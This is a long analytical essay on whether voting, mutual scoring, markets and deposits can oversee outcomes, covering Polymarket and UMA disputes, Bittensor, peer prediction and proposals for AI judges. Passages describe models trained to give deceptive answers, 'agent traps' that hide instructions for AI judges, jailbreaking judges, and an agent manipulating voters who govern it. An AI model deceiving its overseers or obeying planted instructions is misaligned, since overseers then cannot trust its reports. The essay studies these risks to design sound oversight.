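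A vote in March 2026 suggests that expectations do influence voters. About $12 million in bets depended on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed a conversation. Devor (2026) reports in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, a Barron's investigation, that a voter with roughly 10 percent of the vote announced a Yes vote on Discord, and the market's odds of Yes rose as high as 96.5 percent without any news. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the answer became No. Some may have changed their minds about what the rules required, while others may have changed their guess about which side would win.

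### The Ukraine minerals vote

A year earlier, UMA's token holders had voted against Polymarket's advice. The bet asked whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025, and about $7 million had been traded on it. In late March, with no agreement reached, someone proposed settling it as Yes. Others disputed the proposal, and Polymarket published a clarification that it was too early to settle the bet. The token holders voted Yes anyway, so people who had correctly bet on No lost their money. The two governments signed a minerals deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

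Reports at the time attributed 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the votes, to one large holder using several accounts. Blockchain data showed that BornTooLate.eth, one account critics blamed, had about 1.3 million tokens and was one of the five largest voters. Both figures could be right if the holder had other accounts. Because a quarter of the votes is not a majority, other holders must have voted Yes too.

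UMA's supporters denied that anyone had attacked the system and said the oracle had worked as it should. Polymarket also defended the voting process, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). In statements quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its own clarification and called the situation "unprecedented". It still refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure". Devor describes another case in which Polymarket did refund traders after disagreeing with a UMA vote.

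The defence is right in a narrow sense. No one is known to have broken into the voting system or stolen a key, and the side with the most votes won. The rules produced a false answer while working normally, which makes the case more useful as evidence about incentives. The result can be explained without a bribe, because once a large holder seemed to favour Yes, others had a financial reason to follow, whatever they believed. It is not known whether they followed for that reason.

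Liu and colleagues propose adding a second level of review. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer. Voters who had backed a false answer would lose stake, which would compensate the people they had harmed. The system would accept a disputed market only if the stake needed to control the vote was at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. In a simulation using past Polymarket disputes and the paper's baseline assumptions about the cost of checking, 99 percent of the accepted markets needed at most about $120 each in rewards to attract enough voters.

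That would be cheap, but it depends on the trusted reviewer being honest and competent. The proposal still uses voting to settle routine disputes but lets an institution make the final decision, which is close to what Schneider recommended for blockchains in general.

### Voters who have bets of their own

Devor's team at Barron's randomly sampled 50 markets settled during a four-month period by votes of UMA's token holders, whom Polymarket describes as impartial. In 36 of the markets, at least one voter had a live bet on the question, and in every case the vote matched the bet.

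This doesn't prove that the bets determined the votes, because someone who sincerely believes the answer is Yes may bet on Yes and then vote for it. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes. Polymarket argued that voters can lose part of their stake if they vote incorrectly. But the penalty applies to whoever votes with the minority, so it discourages a false vote only when the voter expects most others to vote truthfully.

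A simple example shows which voters to worry about. Suppose a voter will win $20,000 if the answer is Yes, and will lose $1,000 of stake by ending up on the losing side. The evidence favours No, and the others will choose No unless this voter tips the result. If *d* is the chance of tipping it, voting Yes is profitable when

20,000*d* > 1,000(1 − *d*),

or when *d* is above 1 in 21. A small holder has almost no chance of deciding a vote, so a bet gives that person little reason to vote dishonestly. Someone with a tenth of the tokens might easily pass the threshold. Lambur's reply is therefore reassuring about small voters, but the danger comes mainly from large ones.

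*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis which found that the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power in most disputes. At least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts. The *Journal* found at least one voter with a direct stake in only about one in five disputes. Barron's found a much higher share, perhaps because it covered a different period or matched accounts differently. Neither analysis could count bets that voters placed through accounts that had not been linked to them.

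A prominent voter known as Scout admitted to regularly voting on questions while holding bets on them. Scout defended the practice to the *Journal*, saying the choice was between "traders with a conflict of interest, or morons with no conflict of interest". Informed voters with no stake are hard to find because learning enough to judge an obscure question takes work, and people who have bet on it have already done that work. Courts and regulators deal with this by paying experts who have no stake in the case, which costs more.

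Voters are also getting busier. UMA held 354 votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. By mid-May, more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration that year, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket says that only 0.21 percent of its markets led to a vote over twelve months, so the increase may mostly reflect the site's growth. But some disputes involve a lot of money. A bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit drew more than $200 million in trades. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an even larger market, with $345 million in trades, depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders had half of the voting power. All the UMA tokens in existence had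 been worth only about $46 million a month earlier. A manipulator could not have won the full $345 million, because total trading can count the same money several times.

Honest people could disagree about the suit and the Iran deal, unlike the minerals bet. Kalshi, a rival company that settles its own markets, tries to prevent such disagreements with careful wording, but that may help less than it seems. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave four AI models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket bets, half of which had been disputed, and asked them to identify the disputed ones. The best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from confusing events and conflicting reports, though a better model might have noticed wording problems that these four missed.

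### What the whitelist changed

In August 2025 UMA announced a whitelist of who may propose answers for Polymarket. Anyone may still dispute a proposal, and token holders still make the final decision (UMA, *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers*, 2025). *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025), the formal proposal for the change, also let Polymarket adjust the bond and the waiting period.

UMA wanted fewer bad proposals. Newcomers often proposed answers that were wrong or too early, sometimes encouraged by people who planned to profit by disputing them. To join the first list, a proposer needed at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95 percent. The 37 addresses that qualified had made 96 percent of all proposals and were 99.7 percent accurate, compared with 85.8 percent for everyone else. By these figures, the other 4 percent of proposals contained about two-thirds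 of the mistakes.

Polymarket began to enforce the list on 5 September. Over the next month, there were 59 percent fewer wrong proposals and 68 percent fewer disputes than in August, according to UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025). UMA then lowered the requirement to five proposals in six months so that markets would settle faster, and the list grew to 156 addresses in October and 177 in November. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* lists much the same criteria today but adds that Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, can change the list at its discretion. Polymarket's rules still state that anyone can propose, but this is true only of markets where Polymarket has chosen not to use a whitelist.

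The list solved a real problem, but not the one in the minerals case, because it places no limit on the voters who approved the premature Yes. It might have blocked that proposal, since a proposer with a record to protect would have been more careful. The accuracy figures can't reveal bad votes if, as seems likely, UMA counts a proposal as accurate when it matches the final settlement. By that measure, the Yes proposal in the minerals case was accurate. One critic quoted by Polymarket Guide, an independent handbook, similarly objected that the weakness was in verifying proposals, not in making them.

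Risk Labs has since added an automated system that flags doubtful proposals and extends the time for disputing them. Risk Labs staff decide when the extension ends. An unflagged sports result can become final in as little as 15 minutes. In July 2026, OpenZeppelin (2026) audited a new contract that connects UMA to the second version of Polymarket's system. OpenZeppelin assumed that the operators with special permissions are honest, and noted that a Polymarket administrator or arbitrator can settle a market directly, which matters if a request to UMA gets stuck. Token holders still vote on disputes, but identifiable organisations now control more of the process around the vote.

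### Changing what the judge sees

An honest judge can still give a bad verdict if someone has altered the evidence. Many smart contracts use a market price as evidence, and a trader with enough money may be able to move that price. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites a count of 41 such attacks in 2022, with total losses above $400 million.

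The October 2022 attack on Mango Markets, an exchange and lender on the Solana blockchain, was one of the largest such attacks. Mango let users borrow against the current market value of their holdings. A trader, Avraham Eisenberg, built up a large position in Mango's own thinly traded token, drove its price up more than tenfold in under an hour, and borrowed about $110 million against the paper profit. When the price fell back, the collateral was worth far less than the loans. Mango's oracle had reported the price correctly, but the design was flawed because it allowed loans against a price that one person could afford to move.

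Eisenberg returned about $67 million in a deal with Mango's token holders. A jury in New York convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in April 2024, but in May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. Prosecutors had brought the two commodities charges in the wrong district. On the wire fraud charge, the judge found no proof that Eisenberg had made a false statement to Mango, which lent money automatically and had no rule against what he did. The ruling suggests that designers can't count on a court to supply a rule they left out, though it doesn't make price manipulation legal.

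A less dramatic version affected Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin bets, which pay out according to whether the price has risen or fallen by the end. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after Polymarket launched these bets, bitcoin trading jumped just before each settlement and the price then tended to reverse. The jump was largest when the bet was still close to even about ten seconds before the end, which is when a small push to the price is most likely to change the winner. *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (Heid, 2026) reports that the study covered about 16,000 bets over two months and estimated that ordinary traders lost a net $1.28 million. The 821 suspected manipulators made $8.2 million in gross profit.

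The unusual trading largely disappeared in 15-minute bets. Dai and colleagues also suggested settling bets on an average price. If a trader pushes the price up by 0.06 percent for the last ten seconds, the average over the last minute rises by only 0.01 percent. Polymarket now uses time-weighted averages for these bets, so this problem had a fairly simple technical fix.

A bet is harder to protect when it depends on one organisation's account of events. Some Polymarket bets depend on the Institute for the Study of War's maps of the fighting in Ukraine. In November 2025 the institute disclosed an unauthorised edit to its map. The edit showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad just before a bet on the town's capture closed, and it disappeared soon afterwards. In March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent at *The Times of Israel*, described death threats from bettors who wanted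 him to rewrite a report about an Iranian missile strike because a Polymarket bet depended on it.

Some bets give an outside company this power in their written rules. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* described one in December 2026, a bet on whether any bitcoin will leave the wallets of the currency's unknown inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto. A transaction counts only if the data company Arkham labels the wallet as Satoshi's, and it stops counting if Arkham removes the label. Nobody has alleged tampering in this case. But a bet like this is only as secure as its least protected part, so millions of dollars in staked tokens do little to protect it if someone can change the verdict by frightening a reporter or persuading an employee to change a label.

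### AI models as judges

Tomašev and colleagues compare the AI judge in their proposed agent market to a blockchain oracle. In a footnote, they add that AI judges need strong protection against manipulation and jailbreaking (inputs that make a model ignore its rules), should come from independent bodies, and should undergo strict performance tests. They also warn about "agent traps", instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or database for a model to read. A judge that consulted such a page would be much like UMA's voters looking at an altered map.

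Kota tested how accurately AI models settle prediction markets. Kota gave three models (GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) the same search results on 1,189 questions from Kalshi and compared their answers with Kalshi's decisions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering No | 59.0% |
| Best single model | 82.4% |
| Three models answer separately, with votes weighted by confidence | 83.4% |
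| Three models discuss the question before answering | about 76% |
| Only the 47% of questions on which all three agreed with high confidence | 97.9% |

Adding two more judges barely helped, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. If three judges were each right 82 percent of the time and their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be right about 91 percent of the time. Kota's result suggests that models from different companies may not provide the independent layers of defence that Tomašev and colleagues count on.

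Discussion made the models less accurate, apparently because a confident but wrong model could persuade the others to abandon a correct answer. The models talked as a group rather than debating before a separate judge, so the setup more closely resembles UMA's voters on Discord, where one confident announcement can change many votes.

Kota suggests settling the unanimous, confident cases automatically and sending the rest to people. Based on the figures, the models' weighted vote was right on only about 71 percent of those remaining cases, so people would still have a lot of work. All three models are weak by late-2026 standards, and newer ones would probably score higher.

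Wen and colleagues instead tested whether AI models would reach the same verdicts as UMA's voters. On 259 disputed markets, five models agreed with UMA between 71 and 90 percent of the time. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each vote, but a model searching the web may still have found the result. More importantly, agreeing with UMA doesn't show that a model was right, since one that correctly answered No on the minerals deal would have scored lower for it.

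Neither experiment gave anyone a reason to deceive the judge. In an agent market, every agent would profit from a favourable verdict and could learn from thousands of past verdicts what the judge tends to accept. A model that is right 98 percent of the time on ordinary questions might do much worse on work designed to fool it.

### Tests of independence

High accuracy on past cases is therefore not enough to show that a judge is independent. A better test would include cases where the testers know the right answer and somebody has a strong reason to want the wrong one. Testers could mix these cases with real ones so that the judge could not recognise them. If a judge got 300 in a row right, the testers could be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar cases was below 1 percent. They could be much less confident about how it would respond to kinds of pressure they had not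 tried.

The most informative cases for human voters are those in which a voter's bet conflicts with clear evidence. Barron's found that votes and bets always matched, but honest voters who bet on what they believe would produce the same pattern. If voters with bets made more mistakes than those without, and the mistakes favoured their own side, that would be good evidence of bias. UMA could make this easier to study by requiring voters to disclose their bets. It could also have a separate panel re-examine a random sample of votes without knowing the result, to measure accuracy independently of the voters.

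AI judges are easier to test because a developer can run the same case many times. The developer could change only which side stands to gain, or which company's agent did the work, and check whether the verdict changes. The developer could also let outsiders try to win false verdicts with misleading arguments and altered sources, for prizes close to what a real cheat would earn. A second judge from another company adds little protection if the same tricks fool it, so the developer could test for that too.

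## Do prices and mutual ratings track quality?

UMA's voters and AI judges both have to work out what happened before they can give a verdict. Other mechanisms pay participants to score one another, or to predict what a well-informed person would conclude. The people running these mechanisms don't need to know the right answer, which makes the mechanisms attractive for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers. But participants may find it easier to agree with each other than to judge quality.

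### Bittensor's market for AI work

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO (no relation to the deposit scheme of the same name). It consists of subnets, each of which buys one kind of work, such as translation or answers to prompts. In Bittensor, miners do the work, and validators test the miners and score the quality of their work. About every 72 minutes, the network combines the scores and hands out new tokens. Until early 2025, 41 percent of a subnet's payments went to miners, 41 percent to validators and their backers, and 18 percent to the subnet's creator.

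Bittensor weights validators' scores by their stake. It finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake met or exceeded, and lowers any score above that to the same level. Suppose three validators with 40, 35 and 25 percent of the stake give a miner 2, 3 and 9 points. Validators with 60 percent of the stake gave at least 3, so the network reduces the 9 to 3. Validators earn more if they have a large stake and if their scores stay close to the consensus. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, they also benefit from scoring the same miners consistently over time.

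*BitTensor* (Rao, Steeves and colleagues, 2021), the project's white paper, accepts that the network can't audit a score and that most participants would otherwise inflate their own. It claims that the design resists collusion by groups with up to half of the network's weight. In the paper's simulation, honest participants start with 51 percent of the stake and colluders with 49 percent. New tokens go disproportionately to the more trusted group, so the colluders' share falls to 41 percent after 11 rounds and to about 0.01 percent after 100. But the simulation assumes an honest majority from the start, and Bittensor still describes its current scoring rule as resilient only "when majority stake is honest".

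In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) collected 6.66 million daily records of 121,567 wallets in all 64 Bittensor subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. They measured how closely pay correlated with stake and with performance. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| | Stake and pay | Performance and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Validators | 0.80 to 0.95 | about 0.50 |
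| Miners | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Stake predicted rewards better than performance did for both validators and miners. For validators this is partly by design, since the rules pay them according to stake. The result for miners is more surprising, because the published formula gives them no credit for their own stake. Miners earn the same token they stake, however, so higher rewards may lead to larger stakes rather than the reverse. The performance measure is also weak, because it reflects agreement among validators. Nobody checked the miners' work independently, so the study can't show whether Bittensor pays for good AI output. Both researchers work at FLock.io, a company that also builds decentralised AI.

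Their evidence on concentration is stronger. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held about 90 percent of the stake, and in most subnets fewer than 2 percent of wallets together held a majority. These wallets may not have colluded, and the count includes miners, who don't score anyone. Still, even if the white paper's claim is correct, it may offer little protection, because a handful of people may hold half of the stake.

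Lui and Sun calculate that ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 percent. The calculation assumes that large holders would not respond by spreading their tokens over more wallets, a tactic that also weakens quadratic voting.

### Validators who copied each other

Paying validators for agreement also encouraged copying. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large validators used to read the other validators' public scores, estimate the consensus and submit that. They matched the consensus more closely than validators who did their own tests, so they earned more per token staked, and they avoided the cost of testing. Checking could therefore reduce a validator's pay on Bittensor, whereas on a rollup it may just earn nothing.

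Bittensor responded by having validators submit encrypted scores that become public only later, so copiers have only old information. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Opentensor, the organisation behind the network, simulated this change using past data and a hypothetical copier with 5 percent of the stake. With delays of up to about a day, the copier earned less than the median validator in 20 of 30 subnets. But its income never fell far enough to make it more profitable to stop copying and back another validator, who would take an 18 percent commission. Opentensor therefore expected some copying to continue.

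A third version of the repair launched in December 2024, according to Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0*. In August 2025 the staking company TrustedStake said copiers' advantage had become negligible, as TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* reported. TrustedStake partly credited its own system, so it is not a neutral source. Even if the returns are now equal, a copier still avoids the work of testing.

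The delay also works only if miners' rankings change. If the best miner stays the best for weeks, yesterday's scores are good enough to copy. Bittensor advises subnets to demand continual improvement, but some services are valuable because they stay the same.

A larger change came on 13 February 2025. Until then, the 64 largest validators had decided how to divide new tokens among subnets. Afterwards, the division depended on stake across the whole network. Lui and Sun expected this to affect concentration, but their data end the day before the change, so their figures describe only the old system. None of these repairs gave Bittensor an independent measure of quality. Allen and colleagues make a related complaint that work on decentralised AI in general has mostly shown it is feasible, and still needs to compare its costs directly with those of centralised services.

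### Peer prediction

For work with no clear right answer, such as summaries, Opentensor suggests a different payment rule called peer prediction, which rewards a report for how well it predicts someone else's. In an invented example, two reviewers independently read 100 AI answers. Both find a fault in 8 of them, the first reviewer alone finds one in 12 more, the second alone finds one in another 12, and neither finds one in the remaining 68.

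If two reviewers each earn $1 whenever their reports match, a reviewer who finds a fault earns more by not reporting it, because the other reviewer will have found one only 40 percent of the time. Peer prediction corrects this by paying more for agreement on the rarer report, for example $3 when both report a fault. The table shows the average pay for each report if the other reviewer is honest.

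| What the reviewer found | Report a fault | Report no fault |
|---|---|---|
| A fault, when every match pays $1 | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| A fault, when matching on faults pays $3 | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| No fault, when matching on faults pays $3 | $0.45 | $0.85 |

Under the new rule, reviewers earn the most by reporting honestly, whatever they found. But honest reviewers earn an average of only 92 cents per answer. If both reviewers always report a fault, they earn $3 every time without reading anything. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is called an uninformative equilibrium.

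People do find such equilibria. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested peer prediction in *Trick or Treat*, an online experiment in which groups of players repeatedly reported private information for money. The players learned to coordinate on reports that revealed nothing, even in versions of the game where some of these equilibria were absent or unattractive. When pay did not depend on other players' reports, most players told the truth. This supports Schneider's worry that incentives can displace honest habits.

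A later rule, which Opentensor also describes, pays reviewers only for agreement beyond what would occur anyway. It subtracts how often their reports agree on different answers from how often they agree on the same answer. With a $1 payment, honest reviewers in the example agree 76 percent of the time on the same answer and 68 percent of the time on different ones, so they earn 8 cents on average. Reviewers who always give the same report agree 100 percent of the time in both cases and earn nothing.

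### Scoring language models

In Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, AI models are the ones being scored. Several models answer a question, and a small model called the expert estimates how likely one of the answers is, before and after it reads another. An answer's score is

log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer).

An answer scores about 0.69 if reading it doubles the estimated probability of another answer, and about −0.69 if reading it halves that probability. A stock answer that every model always gives scores zero, because it makes no other answer easier to predict. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start with the same beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives them a higher score. A weaker version of the result holds for a large, varied group of models whose beliefs differ.

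The researchers tested peer prediction on 37,079 questions in 85 subjects. In one experiment, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters (a rough measure of size) to give deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with 0.135 billion parameters. The model recovered most of the lost accuracy, and did better than when a judge 50 times the expert's size rated the answers directly.

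The method worked best when the expert was much weaker than the models it scored. Qiu and colleagues compare such an expert to a juror who can't solve the case alone and so depends heavily on testimony, which makes a misleading witness more damaging and easier to spot. The method could fail when the expert was about as large as the models it scored, or larger. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, answers with higher scores were slightly more likely to be wrong, and asking a model of that size to judge directly worked better.

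The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. On single questions, an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself between 44 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the models. A developer would therefore need many questions to tell the two apart.

Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. One expert penalized deception when a single model was deceptive but rewarded it when two or three were. A much smaller expert generally still favoured honesty, though results were mixed when three models were deceptive. The deceptive models each followed the same instruction separately, so the test doesn't cover deliberate coordination. The results still suggest a limit like Bittensor's, since both systems may depend on an honest majority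 that neither can guarantee.

### Predicting what a person would conclude

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, proposed training two models. One predicts what a person will think about a question after hearing the arguments, and the other tries to change that prediction. Suppose the question is whether a bridge design is safe, and the first model predicts a 70 percent chance that the person will say yes. The second model points out a weak joint, and the prediction falls to 30 percent. It then points out a support that protects the joint, and the prediction rises to 80 percent. The exchange continues until new arguments stop moving the prediction. According to *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), the person finally reads the arguments and answers the question, and developers use the answer to improve the first model. They keep that model and discard the other.

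The first model acts like a market maker, and its prediction is the price. If a trader could profit from any argument that moved the price, a stable price should already reflect every argument that anyone could make. But the price would reflect what persuades people, and Hubinger acknowledges that people might find false arguments more convincing than true ones. One early commenter argued that debate is more powerful than market making, because a debate's judge can rely on a huge tree of possible arguments after reading only one branch.

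The second model must also be short-sighted, optimising only for the next change in the prediction. A model that planned ahead could earn more by giving out information in small pieces. But short-sighted rewards can favour misleading answers. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which an evaluator thinks an event is 10 percent likely. One fact raises this to 40 percent, but a second fact puts the first in context and brings it down to 20. If the evaluator pays for whatever seems useful at the time, the first fact alone looks about seven times as valuable as both together, by a standard logarithmic measure.

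This problem is most serious when a person rates an answer only once. In Hubinger's procedure, the model could earn another reward by supplying the second fact in the next round, because that would move the prediction again. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting an AI buyer inspect a piece of information and then buy more information about it before deciding what to pay for the original piece. They concede that their version for training AI is still imperfect.

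*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simple form of market making with existing models. Two copies of a model played the market's two roles for up to ten rounds, on questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Accuracy rose by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points for the Qwen models, depending on the set of questions, but two open models from OpenAI became slightly less accurate on four of the five sets. The researchers assigned the roles through prompts, did not train the models with rewards, and assumed that both copies acted in good faith. The gains may therefore come from giving a model more chances to reconsider, and they provide little evidence of how a model would behave if it profited from moving the price.

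### Markets that make decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government in which people vote on goals and decision markets choose the policies. In a common blockchain version, traders buy and sell a project's token in two markets, one for the case where a proposal passes and one for the case where it fails. If the price is sufficiently higher in the first, the proposal passes and the trades in the second are cancelled.

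A trader can try to cheat by buying heavily in the market for the outcome they want. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested this in a laboratory market where some traders earned more if the price was high. Prices stayed about as accurate as before, because other traders adjusted to the manipulators' offers. But Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) found that manipulators with enough money and a single aim could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them.

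In early 2024, a buyer wanted MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain that had adopted futarchy the year before, to sell tokens at a discount. Heavy buying pushed up the price in the market that assumed the sale would go ahead. Other traders sold at the inflated price, and the proposal failed. This defence depended on traders who had enough money and were paying attention, and the MakerDAO auctions showed that such traders don't always appear. In 2025, the Optimism community also tried using futarchy to choose projects for grants. Traders used play money and greatly overestimated how much the projects would grow, though a market can rank projects correctly even when all its forecasts are too high.

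A decision market can also mislead when nobody manipulates it. Suppose a company's directors must decide whether to withdraw an AI model, and only they have seen its safety tests. If the tests found a serious fault, each share will be worth $60 if they withdraw the model and $40 if they don't. If the tests found nothing, each share will be worth $95 with a withdrawal and $100 without. Traders expect a withdrawal only if there is a fault, so they price the shares at $60 if the model is withdrawn and $100 if it isn't. Withdrawal seems to cost $40 a share, although it would save $20 in the only case where the directors would choose it. The prices are accurate forecasts, but they reflect what a withdrawal would reveal about the tests as well as what it would cause. The pseudonymous writer Dynomight makes this objection in *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025).

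Hanson's suggested remedies include letting insiders trade and making a small share of decisions at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) showed in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that a market can reward honest forecasts if every option has some chance of being chosen and forecasts about unlikely options pay more when those options are chosen. Random choice is reasonable for small grants, but few people would accept even a 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous AI system to keep the forecasts honest.

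Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, accept a similar limit in their plan for governing AI agents. Verified people would pay into one fund to keep an agent running or another to stop it, and the result would determine how much computing power the agent received. Each side's score would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its payments, so broad support would count for more than wealth. Five supporters who paid 4 units each would score 100 and outweigh one objector who paid 36 and scored 36. An independently certified safety limit would override the vote, and the plan excludes catastrophic or irreversible harm, for which Chandra and colleagues consider a market inappropriate. They regard manipulation of the voters by the agent as the main unsolved problem. The plan has no trial results yet.

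### When somebody can check the answers

Optimists' best evidence is the work of Qiu and colleagues, in which a tiny model helped identify honest answers to questions far beyond its ability. The failed attempts to move prices also support their view. But peer prediction did best in mathematics and science, where researchers can often check answers by other means, and gave little or no guidance in the humanities. Sceptics can reasonably ask how an overseer would know which kind of subject a new question resembled. They can also point to Bittensor, where after several years of payments there is still no good public evidence that its scores measure quality.

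As a partial answer, Opentensor suggests mixing in some work whose quality is already known and penalizing validators who misjudge it, much like the random tests for rollup checkers. A mechanism with such tests may not need mutual scoring, though. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argued in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that adding peer prediction to spot checks can increase the number of checks needed to make honesty the better choice, because reviewers can instead agree on something easy to see, such as an answer's length.

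## Do deposits and penalties deter?

Spot checks catch some cheats, but they deter cheating only if the penalty is large enough. Blockchains usually penalize cheats by taking their deposits, so nobody can lose more than they put up. People may also risk little of their own money. In 2020 and 2022, people took control of two blockchain projects largely with votes that came from other people's money. Proposals to make AI agents post bonds have to deal with both problems, and with the possibility that an agent doesn't care about losing its bond.

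### When a penalty is large enough

A penalty deters a purely self-interested participant if

*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *F* is the amount forfeited and *G* is the gain from cheating. Suppose a validator has staked $100,000 and could gain $60,000 by signing a false record, with a 90 percent chance of losing the whole stake. The expected forfeit is $90,000, so honesty is the better choice by $30,000.

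Now suppose the validator has also bet that the network's token will fall, and would make another $50,000 if the false record caused a panic. The total gain would be $110,000, and the validator would expect to come out $20,000 ahead by cheating. Even catching every offender would not deter it, because the gain is larger than the $100,000 stake. At the same rate of detection, deterrence would require a stake of more than $122,000, but the network's designers have no way of knowing about the bet. Qubic's possible gain from its own token was an outside profit of this kind.

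The cost of corruption for a whole network is what an attacker must spend or forfeit to make the mechanism give a false result. If validators have staked $9 billion, and an attack requires those holding a third of it to break the rules and lose their stake, the cost of corruption is about $3 billion. *STAKESURE* (2024) argues from this kind of calculation that slashing makes a network much more expensive to corrupt. But $3 billion is enough only if a false record would earn the attacker less than that. The possible gain is harder to estimate than the stake, which is public, because it depends on every loan, bet and contract that relies on the network.

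### The cost of security without deposits

Bitcoin has no deposits to confiscate, so it relies on making attacks expensive to carry out. The economist Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that this kind of security is extremely costly. Miners keep joining until their costs use up their pay, so what they spend on each block roughly equals what Bitcoin pays for it, *P*. An attacker who wants to rewrite the ledger needs a majority of the mining power, and so must at least match the honest miners' spending for as long as the attack lasts. In simplified form, if an attack takes *t* blocks and would earn *V*, Bitcoin is secure only when

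*P* > *V* / *t*.

Budish puts miners' recent pay at about $250,000 per block, or $36 million a day. By this formula, a six-block attack (about an hour) would cost around $1.5 million. To deter an attack worth $1.5 billion, Bitcoin would have to pay its miners 1,000 times as much, or $36 billion a day, and keep paying even if nobody ever attacked. An attack could cost less than the formula suggests, because a successful attacker also collects the mining rewards. Budish finds that the net cost is zero under ideal conditions for the attacker.

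Budish compares securing Bitcoin with guarding a bank. An ordinary bank needs few guards, because a robber also has to worry about police reinforcements and prison. One police force can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters people without the courts having to try them. Bitcoin has only the guards, so it needs twice as many if the money in the vault doubles.

Nobody has successfully attacked Bitcoin in this way. Budish suggests this may be because Bitcoin's mining machines are useless for anything else, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also make the attacker's machines worthless. Including that loss makes an attack roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as expensive. However, the same collapse would ruin honest miners and everyone who owned bitcoin, and it might attract an attacker who stood to profit from it.

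### Punishing only the guilty

Proof of stake is supposed to avoid this collective punishment by taking money only from the validators who broke the rules. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) shows when that is possible. It considers attackers who make the network confirm two contradictory ledgers, which would let them spend the same money twice.

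| Conditions on the network | Size of the attacker | Can a protocol make every such attack costly without hurting honest participants? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages arrive on time, but honest participants may go offline, as in Bitcoin | At least half of the mining power or stake | No |
| Honest participants stay online, but messages may be delayed for an unknown time | At least a third | No |
| Honest participants stay online, and delays have a known limit | Less than two-thirds of the stake | Yes, with a suitable form of slashing |

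In the Bitcoin case, suppose two groups of equal size build separate ledgers. Each acts as if it has heard nothing from the other, but one group is lying. When both publish their ledgers, a newcomer can't tell which group lied, so any rule that punished the liars would punish the honest group if the roles were reversed.

When delays are unpredictable, attackers can help two honest groups that can't reach each other confirm different ledgers. The attackers may have sold their stake by the time the groups compare records. In this setting, the protocol can't guarantee any punishment, even one that also hurts honest participants.

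Slashing works in the remaining case because the attackers' signatures prove who broke the rules, and honest participants see the proof before the attackers can withdraw their money. The honest participants can then agree on a ledger in which that money is gone. The limit on delays can be days or weeks, which gives people time to contact each other outside the network. This is a good reason for Ethereum to make validators wait before they withdraw a stake.

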